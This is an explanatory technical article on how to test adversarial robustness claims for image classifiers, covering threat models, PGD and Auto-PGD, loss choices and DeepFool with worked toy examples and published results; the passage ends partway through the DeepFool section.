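# Testing Robustness Claims with PGD, DeepFool and RayS

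## What a robustness claim says and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier mislabels it. Most research on the subject concerns images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a neural network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but predicts "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. People often cannot see such changes. The weakness is older than modern image recognition. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the early known instances to 1988, with work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for the simple linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following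 gradients, the derivatives that measure how each pixel affects the output.

Researchers have since published many defences, which train or alter a classifier so that slight changes to an image no longer fool it. They usually report the share of test images that the defended classifier still labels correctly under attack. Three of the attacks used to produce or check such figures are projected gradient descent (PGD), DeepFool and RayS. PGD uses gradients to raise the classifier's loss, a numerical measure of its error, while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit. DeepFool uses gradients to estimate the smallest change that would alter the label, while RayS needs only the predicted labels.

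Random noise would be a far easier test, but a poor one, because an attacker searches for failures that random trials rarely hit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would expose the fault with a probability of just under 0.1 percent, so the system would almost always look the same as one that never fails.

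### The parts of a complete claim

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), the paper that introduced the attack of that name, reports results for a classifier that learned from adversarial examples generated during its training, a method known as adversarial training. The classifier correctly labels 87.4 percent of unaltered images from the dataset CIFAR-10. When an attacker with full access to the network can change each pixel value by up to 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 steps of PGD reduce accuracy to 50.6 percent. A reader needs all six parts of this claim: the dataset, the way of measuring change, the limit on change, the attacker's level of access, the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy.

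The dataset matters because tasks differ in difficulty. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers commonly allow a change of 0.3, about ten times as much as on CIFAR-10, and a person can often still read the digit.

Norm and budget together fix which changes count. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write the condition out. An attack on an image x with true label y succeeds if it finds a change δ that meets three requirements:

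- the predicted label of x + δ differs from y;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the stated norm;
- every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The budget ε is the maximum allowed size ‖δ‖ of the change to an image. This size is the largest change to any one pixel value in the ℓ∞ norm, and the Euclidean length of the whole change in the ℓ2 norm. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which papers often round to 0.031. It equals eight of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

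A budget in one norm does not translate into the other. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses for CIFAR-10. Conversely, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The ℓ2 scale also varies from paper to paper. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises the length by the number of pixels, so its ℓ2 budgets are 0.005.

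A robustness claim should include clean accuracy because robustness alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is immune to all attacks, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10 percent with or without an attack. A defence that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be useless where attacks are rare.

The stated limits on an attacker, called a threat model, cover what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, which is harder). According to Carlini and colleagues, the threat model makes a claim falsifiable, and both the defender and the attacker must keep to it. Breaking an ℓ2 defence with a change outside its ℓ2 budget reveals something useful about the classifier but does not refute the claim.

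These norm budgets have little direct connection to real attackers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. The converse does not follow, so a classifier that scores well at 8/255 may still fail on cropped images.

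### What the attacker may see

White-box attacks such as PGD and DeepFool need access to the model's parameters and gradients. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the class scores, given either as probabilities or as logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities). In a decision-based attack such as RayS, the attacker sees only the predicted label for each input.

Sources classify attacks differently. NIST counts both score-based and decision-based attacks as black-box. Chen and Gu use "black-box" only for attacks that use the model's scores and call label-only attacks "hard-label", so a row marked "black-box" in their tables is a score-based attack. Brendel and colleagues add a category for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target.

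A white-box attacker knows everything that a label-only attacker knows, so a classifier that withstood every possible white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack within the same budget. The reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues rule out relying on hiding how a defence works. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and keeps secret only what the defender can easily replace, such as new random numbers for each input. They also reject tight limits on the attacker's computation, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Limits on queries are more plausible for an attacker who must go through somebody else's service.

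### Two ways to measure robustness

One can fix the budget and count survivors. Robust accuracy at ε, written R(ε) here, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Carlini and colleagues state the general form as an expected worst-case loss,

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this expression equals 1 − R(ε).

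Researchers can also measure robustness by the minimum adversarial distance d(x), the size of the smallest change to an image x that alters its predicted label. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as distance zero. They report the mean or median distance over the test set.

Robust accuracy R(ε) can be computed from the distances, because it is the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε. Suppose ten images have the ℓ∞ distances 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.035, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. Clean accuracy is 90 percent, since one image is misclassified without any perturbation. Six images have distances above 0.031, so R is 60 percent at that budget, and it falls to 30 percent at ε = 0.05. Sorting the distances and sweeping ε across them gives the whole curve. An attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, gives one point of the curve per run, so the tester must repeat it for each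 further budget or search for the critical budget of each image.

The mean distance to the decision boundary does not determine robust accuracy. If every image is 0.04 from the boundary, robust accuracy at 0.031 is 100 percent. If half the images are at 0.01 and the other half at 0.07, the mean is still 0.04, but robust accuracy is 50 percent.

For a deep network nobody can usually compute d(x) exactly. For a classifier with two pixels it takes a line of algebra, which makes such a classifier a handy yardstick for all three attacks. Let the label be the sign of

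f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2

and take the input x = (0.5, 0.5). Here f = 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the label is positive. The decision boundary, the place where the label changes, is the straight line f = 0.

To reach the line, an attacker has to lower f by 0.3. Under ℓ∞, the most efficient change lowers both pixels by the same amount r, which lowers f by 2r + r = 3r. The true ℓ∞ distance is therefore 0.3/3 = 0.1, and the boundary point is (0.4, 0.4). Under ℓ2, the shortest path is perpendicular to the line and parallel to the gradient (2, 1), whose length is √5. The true ℓ2 distance is therefore 0.3/√5 ≈ 0.134, and the boundary point is (0.38, 0.44). Neither point is the closest under the other norm, since the ℓ2 solution has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.12 and the ℓ∞ solution has an ℓ2 distance of about 0.141.

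### Why the evidence runs one way

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.12 against the two-pixel classifier exceeds the true distance to the boundary, 0.1, so adversarial examples exist. One is (0.38, 0.38), where f = −0.06. An attacker who only tries random points within the budget could easily miss them. The permitted points form a square, and the part beyond the boundary is a small triangle in one corner, with 1/64 of the area. Ten random tries all miss the triangle about 85% of the time, and the tester would then falsely report that the classifier is "robust at 0.12".

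An adversarial example proves that the classifier fails on that image, since anyone can feed it to the classifier, measure the change and see the wrong label. A failed search may mean that no adversarial example exists, or that the search was poor. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to show only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Croce and colleagues state formally that an attack that falls short of the worst permitted change yields an upper bound on true robust accuracy. True robust accuracy on the images tested is therefore at most the 50.6 percent above, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

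The bound assumes a deterministic classifier. If a defence uses random numbers, the same altered image may get a wrong label in one run and the right one in the next. Croce and Hein average over five runs in such cases. Testing only a sample of images also introduces sampling error. Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images. At an accuracy near 50 percent, a sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way for the whole dataset.

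A search can fail for simple reasons, such as too few steps, or because of a more troublesome problem called gradient masking, where the classifier's gradients become useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples stay where they were. Suppose a defender changed the two-pixel classifier to output only +1 or −1 instead of f(x). The gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows gradients would not move, even though the boundary would still be 0.1 away.

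A certificate supplies the missing side. It is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label of a given image. The share of test images that have both a correct label and such a proof bounds robust accuracy from below:

certified share ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein compare a verified lower bound of 93.32 percent on robust accuracy with an upper bound of 93.96 percent obtained by attack. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. But in 2019 Carlini and colleagues observed that proofs often required a specially designed network and were often intractable to compute even for networks of modest size. A proof also covers only the images it has been applied to. Most defences therefore have only an upper bound, which evaluators try to lower.

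### Combining attacks image by image

The cheapest way to push it down is to combine attacks properly. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, and three attacks with the same norm and budget produce these results:

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 6, 7 | 80% |
| A, B and C together | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Images 1 to 7 each have a known adversarial example within the budget, and only images 8, 9 and 10 survived all three attacks, so the reported robust accuracy should be 30 percent. A tester who reports only the strongest single attack would give 60 percent. Attack C is the weakest of the three, but only it broke image 7.

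Let s(a, x) be 1 if the classifier still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is the mean over images of the minimum over attacks of s(a, x). It cannot exceed the minimum over attacks of the mean, which is the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend the image-by-image figure for the further reason that it avoids verdicts such as "defence one is better against attack X, defence two against attack Y", which are not very informative when one of the attacks is weak. The calculation makes sense only if all the attacks follow the same threat model.

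The gain from combining attacks varies across real classifiers. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured accuracies of 44.75, 44.28, 44.75 and 53.10 percent. Together the attacks reduced accuracy to 44.04 percent, only 0.24 points below the strongest single attack. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, the same four attacks gave 39.99, 32.34, 79.28 and 20.44 percent, and together they gave 18.50 percent, 1.94 points below the strongest. The third figure equals that classifier's clean accuracy, so the third attack had not broken a single image, and a tester who used it alone would have found no weakness in the defence.

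## Evidence from PGD, which raises the loss within a fixed budget

Croce and Hein observed in 2020 that most defence papers relied on PGD alone or on weaker versions of it. The gradient of the predicted label is zero almost everywhere, so it gives an attacker no direction to follow. The attacker instead raises a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to grow as the classifier nears a mistake. This is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label y. Cross-entropy is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. PGD increases this loss, but its name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is equivalent to decreasing its negative.

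### From one step to many

The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ multiplies each pixel's change by its own slope and adds up the products. An ℓ∞ budget limits every pixel separately, so the attacker gains most by moving each one the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

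This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole change, so the best change follows the gradient itself, x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖₂. Pixels with larger gradient magnitudes therefore change more.

The earlier two-pixel classifier, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, labels the input (0.5, 0.5) correctly. The label becomes wrong when f turns negative, so −f can serve as the loss. Its gradient is (−2, −1), with signs (−1, −1). At ε = 0.12, one step along these signs leads to (0.38, 0.38), where f = −0.06 and the label is wrong. One step is enough here because f has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step based on the gradient at the start can miss the adversarial examples.

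Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their method. The attacker starts at the original image and moves every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign. The attacker then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Kurakin and colleagues also held adversarial images up to a phone camera connected to an ImageNet photo classifier, and a large number still fooled it.

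Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the same procedure as projected gradient descent:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ).

The projection Π returns any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel, so with a budget of 0.031, a pixel that starts at 0.98 must stay between 0.949 and 1. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps along g/‖g‖₂, shrinks any change longer than ε back to length ε, and clips to valid pixel values. This clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values, so the change stays within the budget. Taking the gradient's sign or dividing the gradient by its length makes α a fixed distance, so each step is equally long whether the loss is nearly flat or steep.

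With ε = 0.12 and α = 0.05, the two-pixel case runs as follows:

| Step | Before clipping | After clipping | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.40) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.38, 0.38) | −0.06 |

The second step lands exactly on the decision boundary. The third overshoots the budget, and the clipped point has the wrong label. At ε = 0.08, clipping stops the second step at (0.42, 0.42), where f = 0.06, and every later step ends at the same point. The attack correctly fails, because the boundary is 0.1 away. Under ℓ2, three steps of 0.05 lower f from 0.3 to 0.188, 0.076 and −0.035, so PGD succeeds at a budget of 0.15, slightly more than the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, 0.134.

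Testers usually run PGD from several random points within the budget, and an image counts as broken if any run finds an adversarial example. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of R runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. At p = 0.5, that is 75 percent for two runs and about 97 percent for five.

### Does PGD stand for every first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues also used restarts as evidence for a bolder claim. They proposed that PGD could represent all first-order attacks, meaning those that use only gradients. If so, a network that withstood PGD would withstand the others too.

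Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on normally trained and on adversarially trained networks. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, yet the final losses for any one image clustered tightly, without outliers. If 100,000 starts lead to nearly the same loss, another gradient method is unlikely to find a much higher one. They compared this with cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker has limited computing time. They worded the claim as a conjecture and conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely reach them.

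Their evidence concerns the value of one surrogate loss, whereas a tester wants to know about labels. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, constructed a case in which the difference matters. The input is a single number, the classifier has three classes, and each logit is a straight-line function of the input. The attacker uses the margin loss,

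max z_i − z_y, with the maximum over all wrong classes i,

which is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Moving left raises one wrong class until it overtakes the true one. Moving right raises the other wrong class, but never far enough within the budget. The margin therefore rises on both sides, and a run that starts on the right climbs to the right-hand limit and stays there with the correct label. Half of all random starts fail in this way.

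An attacker can avoid this trap by taking the wrong classes one at a time and raising z_i − z_y for each. Gowal and colleagues call this attack MultiTargeted, and they compared it with ordinary PGD in a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16 percent of the time, or 92.39 percent if only one wrong class was within reach. MultiTargeted always found one, and they prove that it must for linear classifiers, given one restart per wrong class. With more classes, ordinary PGD did worse when fewer of them were within reach, and few usually are when the classifier is good. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where they could construct examples that favour either attack.

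MultiTargeted uses only gradients, so PGD with a single loss is not the strongest first-order attack. How far it falls short depends on the network. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released to 88.36 percent on MNIST and 44.03 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with the "more than 89%" and 46 percent in their paper. Carefully tuned ordinary PGD reduced the MNIST accuracy slightly further, to 88.21 percent. The conjecture was therefore nearly right about the networks that prompted it, but badly wrong about a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. On that network, Croce and Hein measured 85.73 percent accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.54 percent under PGD with the margin loss, using the same steps, budget and number of restarts.

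### Fixed steps and cycles

Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. To see how the step size can cause a failure, suppose only one pixel matters, the loss peaks when that pixel has changed by 0.02, and the model's label is wrong for changes between 0.015 and 0.03. PGD starts at 0 with α = 0.05. Its first step goes to 0.05, past the peak, where the slope points back toward 0. PGD then alternates between 0 and 0.05 and never finds the wrong label. A step size of 0.025 would have found it on the first step.

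Such cycles are common in real networks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that in PGD with a fixed step, each point determines the next, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats forever. They store a short fingerprint of every change the attack tries and stop the attack as soon as one recurs. On 12 published robust networks, with up to 1,000 iterations per image, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy as standard PGD and used 2 to 96 percent fewer iterations.

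A long PGD run may do little searching. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the median image that survived began to cycle within 33 iterations, so the remaining 967 would only have revisited old points. When PGD did break an image, it typically needed two or three iterations. But on two of the four CIFAR-100 networks, most surviving images went through all 1,000 iterations without a repeat.

Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations at almost any step size, and they warned against judging an attack by its number of iterations. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen the same plateau and taken it as a sign that PGD maximizes the loss well. But the loss also stops rising when an attack gets stuck, so a plateau could have either cause.

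A tester can use the saved iterations for new random starts. When Doldo and colleagues did this on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points, so the new starts found few adversarial examples that PGD had missed by cycling.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's own remedy, Auto-PGD, changes the step size during the run. It begins with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to send any pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

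- fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. In the one-pixel example, halving once from 0.05 to 0.025 would end the cycle.

The tester has to choose only the number of iterations, which determines the checkpoints. The first comes after 22 percent of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. A run that halves its step at all eight ends with a step of ε/128. Long early steps let the attack explore the whole permitted set, and shorter later steps let it raise the loss precisely. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining 75 percent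 of the new step with 25 percent of the previous move.

Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with PGD plus momentum on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on all four networks. When it was given more iterations, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the exploratory phase lasted longer.

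### Vanishing gradients and the choice of loss

A better step size is no help if the gradient is zero. Write ∇z_i for the gradient of the logit of class i, and p_i for the probability of that class. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over all wrong classes i.

When the classifier is very confident in the right answer, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_i is almost 0, so each term is almost zero. In exact arithmetic this would not weaken the attack, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient under ℓ∞. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which cannot represent extremely small values and rounds them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change the input.

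A defender can stall PGD without changing any predictions. Suppose the two-pixel classifier computes its probabilities from 1,000 · f instead of f. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the logit for the correct label then leads by 300, and the probability of the wrong label is about e^−300, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision. PGD with cross-entropy therefore does not move, although the boundary is still 0.1 away. Croce and Hein found a published model whose large logits stalled PGD in this way.

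The margin loss avoids the problem in most cases, because its gradient, ∇z_i − ∇z_y for the strongest wrong class i, contains no probabilities that shrink to nothing. Its value still grows with the scale of the logits, however, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. They therefore divide the margin by another difference between logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

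DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where the maximum again runs over the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the true class. The margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the margin loss to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the two-pixel classifier.

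To separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size, Croce and Hein tested 43 models built to withstand ℓ∞ attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. These versions and Auto-PGD each used 100 iterations and five restarts. The table's averages for fixed-step PGD come from the version with momentum and a step of ε/4, which most often gave the lowest accuracy.

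| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, fixed-step PGD | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Replacing fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than 4 points. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but the margin loss failed worse on individual models, where it was up to 21 points behind DLR and never more than 5 points ahead.

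Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on models for which PGD's large step of 2ε worked best. With cross-entropy as the loss, a defence by Zhang and Wang kept 66.79 percent accuracy under PGD with a step of ε/4, 62.03 percent under Auto-PGD and 57.31 percent under PGD with a step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences make the loss surface unsuitable for careful optimisation, so large jumps, which amount to an informed random search, work better.

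Doldo and colleagues dispute the advantage of Auto-PGD and report that plain PGD often matches or beats it, but their evidence should be treated with caution. On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they measured 69.35 percent accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 62.02 percent under PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.47 percent under Auto-PGD with the same loss, on a network by Carmon and colleagues with the same clean accuracy. The two Auto-PGD results differ by almost 8 points on what appears to be the same network, which suggests a difference in set-up. That gap is larger than the advantage that Doldo and colleagues claim for PGD on this network.

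### Imbalanced gradients

A large, accurate gradient can also mislead an attack. An attacker can raise the margin by raising the strongest wrong logit or lowering the true one, and the gradient adds the two effects together. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where these two parts point in opposite directions and the larger one leads away from the adversarial examples. In the paper's toy case, the input is a single number, 0, and the budget is 2. Lowering the true logit pulls the attack strongly to the right, while raising the wrong logit pulls it weakly to the left. PGD therefore moves to +2, where the predicted label is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

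Their Margin Decomposition attack spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on one of the margin's two parts and the other 80 on the full margin. The part used in the first 20 steps alternates from one restart to the next. They ran the attack on 17 CIFAR-10 defences, all based on adversarial training. On six of these, accuracy was more than 2 points lower under Margin Decomposition than under the best of four other attacks, one of which was PGD. The defence by Zhang and Wang kept 69.35 percent accuracy under PGD, 44.89 percent under the best of the four and 42.16 percent under Margin Decomposition.

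Ma and colleagues trace part of the effect to label smoothing, a training technique that moves some of the target probability from the true class to all the others equally. This tends to flatten the gradients of the wrong logits. To check, they trained the same type of network with and without label smoothing. Testing with PGD alone would have suggested a gain in robustness that did not exist. With label smoothing, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network rose from 45.32 to 51.15 percent under PGD but fell from 44.70 to 44.54 percent under Margin Decomposition. The accuracy of a normally trained network rose from 0 to 10.86 percent under PGD and stayed at 0 under Margin Decomposition.

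They also propose a ratio that measures the imbalance by comparing the two parts of the gradient over the pixels where they conflict. Testers can use it as a warning sign but not to rank defences. For example, the defence MART has a higher ratio than JARN-AT1, yet its robust accuracy is 34 points higher.

Imbalanced gradients are less likely to mislead testers who already vary the loss and the target class. A DLR attack that targeted each wrong class in turn cut the accuracy of Zhang and Wang's defence to 37.29 percent without any decomposition. Ma and colleagues' suite of four attacks, which included their own, improved on AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, by at most 0.4 points on any defence.

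### Reading a PGD figure

A PGD run produces more than a final count, and some researchers have tried to learn from the path that it takes. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded these paths for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. He trained three versions of one small network: one normally, one against PGD at ε = 0.1 and one against PGD at ε = 0.2. For each version he took 3,000 test images that it labelled correctly, ran 20 steps of PGD from one random start, and logged the loss, the direction of the gradient and the step at which the label first changed. He measured robust accuracy separately, with three restarts:

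| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Against PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Against PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, since the accuracies of these networks differ by almost 60 points at ε = 0.2. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are to be expected. The networks differed most clearly in the step at which the label first changed. This was almost inevitable, because the share of images whose label never changes is itself a measure of accuracy under the attack.

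His result on gradient directions is more informative. At the first step, successive gradients had a mean cosine similarity of 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. The network with the less steady gradients was more robust, so smooth progress by the attack is not a reliable sign of either strength or weakness. All these results come from a single author, who used one easy dataset and one small architecture and did not check them with a different kind of attack.

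The accuracy of the network trained at 0.1 fell from 72.98 to 8.35 percent when the PGD budget doubled. Readers of a defence paper therefore cannot infer robustness at a larger budget from a PGD result at a smaller one.

How much PGD overestimates robust accuracy depends mostly on the defence. Using PGD with a fixed step size, Doldo and colleagues came within 1 point of the AutoAttack results on the public leaderboard RobustBench for all but one of their ImageNet networks, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. For Zhang and Wang's defence, PGD's estimate was more than 30 points too high. A PGD figure is decent evidence about a network with ordinary adversarial training, but weak evidence about a defence that rescales logits, smooths labels or otherwise reshapes the loss, at least until the tester has tried other losses and targets.

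PGD also does not measure how close an image is to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel case, with a budget of 0.3 and one long step, it would stop at (0.2, 0.2), three times as far from the input as the nearest boundary point.

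## Evidence from DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary

DeepFool starts from an image and looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, with no budget limiting the size of that change. The size of the change it finds estimates the image's minimum adversarial distance. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) started from linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact distance, and applied that formula repeatedly to networks.

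### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier takes its label from the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary f = 0 is then flat, and the gradient is w everywhere. Under ℓ2 the best change runs along the gradient, so it is a multiple of w. Subtracting c·w from the image lowers f by c‖w‖₂², and f reaches zero when c = f(x)/‖w‖₂². The smallest change is therefore

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²,

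and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

At the input (0.5, 0.5), the earlier two-pixel classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 has f = 0.3 and w = (2, 1), so the formula gives r = (−0.12, −0.06).

Under ℓ∞, the smallest change is

r = −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. In the two-pixel case ‖w‖₁ is 3, so r is (−0.1, −0.1). Both formulas are instances of a general one for the ℓp norm, which raises each pixel's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With q = p/(p − 1), pixel i changes by

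rᵢ = −f(x) · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / Σ|wⱼ|^q.

Setting p = 2 gives q = 2 and the ℓ2 formula. As p grows towards infinity, q approaches 1, which gives the ℓ∞ formula.

A tester has to use the version of DeepFool whose norm matches the claim. Suppose a paper claims robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11. The ℓ2 version changes the first pixel by 0.12, which exceeds the budget, so the tester would wrongly count the image as robust. The ℓ∞ version finds an adversarial example at 0.1, which is within the budget.

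### Repeated steps for a network

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and moves to where that linear approximation reaches zero. Because the network's gradient changes from point to point, DeepFool repeats the calculation at each new point until the label changes. For two classes, this is a form of Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function equals zero.

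A classifier with a curved boundary shows what can go wrong. Let f(x) = x₁x₂ − 0.12 and start at (0.8, 0.4). The gradient at any point is (x₂, x₁), and the ℓ2 version of DeepFool proceeds as follows:

| Step | Point | f |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0.6925, 0.1736) | 0.0002 |
| 3 | (0.6924, 0.1733) | 0.00000002 |

Each step brings the image much closer to the boundary, but none crosses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final change by 1.02, which moves the image across. This overshoot inflates the measured distance by 2 percent. In the linear two-pixel case, the ℓ∞ version would report 0.102 instead of 0.1, and a tester with a budget of 0.101 would miss the adversarial example.

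A larger problem is that the attack has not found the nearest boundary point. That point, at about (0.749, 0.160), is 0.245 from the original image, but the attack's change has a length of 0.251 even before the overshoot. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point, not from the original image, so the total change can be longer than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but they believed that its results were good approximations because the changes were very small.

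With more than two classes, DeepFool has to choose which boundary to approach. Write z₀ for the logit of the original label and z_k for that of another class k. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is

d_k = |z_k − z₀| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z₀‖₂,

and DeepFool steps towards the class with the smallest d_k, choosing afresh at every step. The runner-up in score may not be the nearest class. If class A trails by 0.2 and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is about 0.2 away. If class B trails by 0.4 but the gradient difference has length 4, its boundary is only 0.1 away, and DeepFool heads for B.

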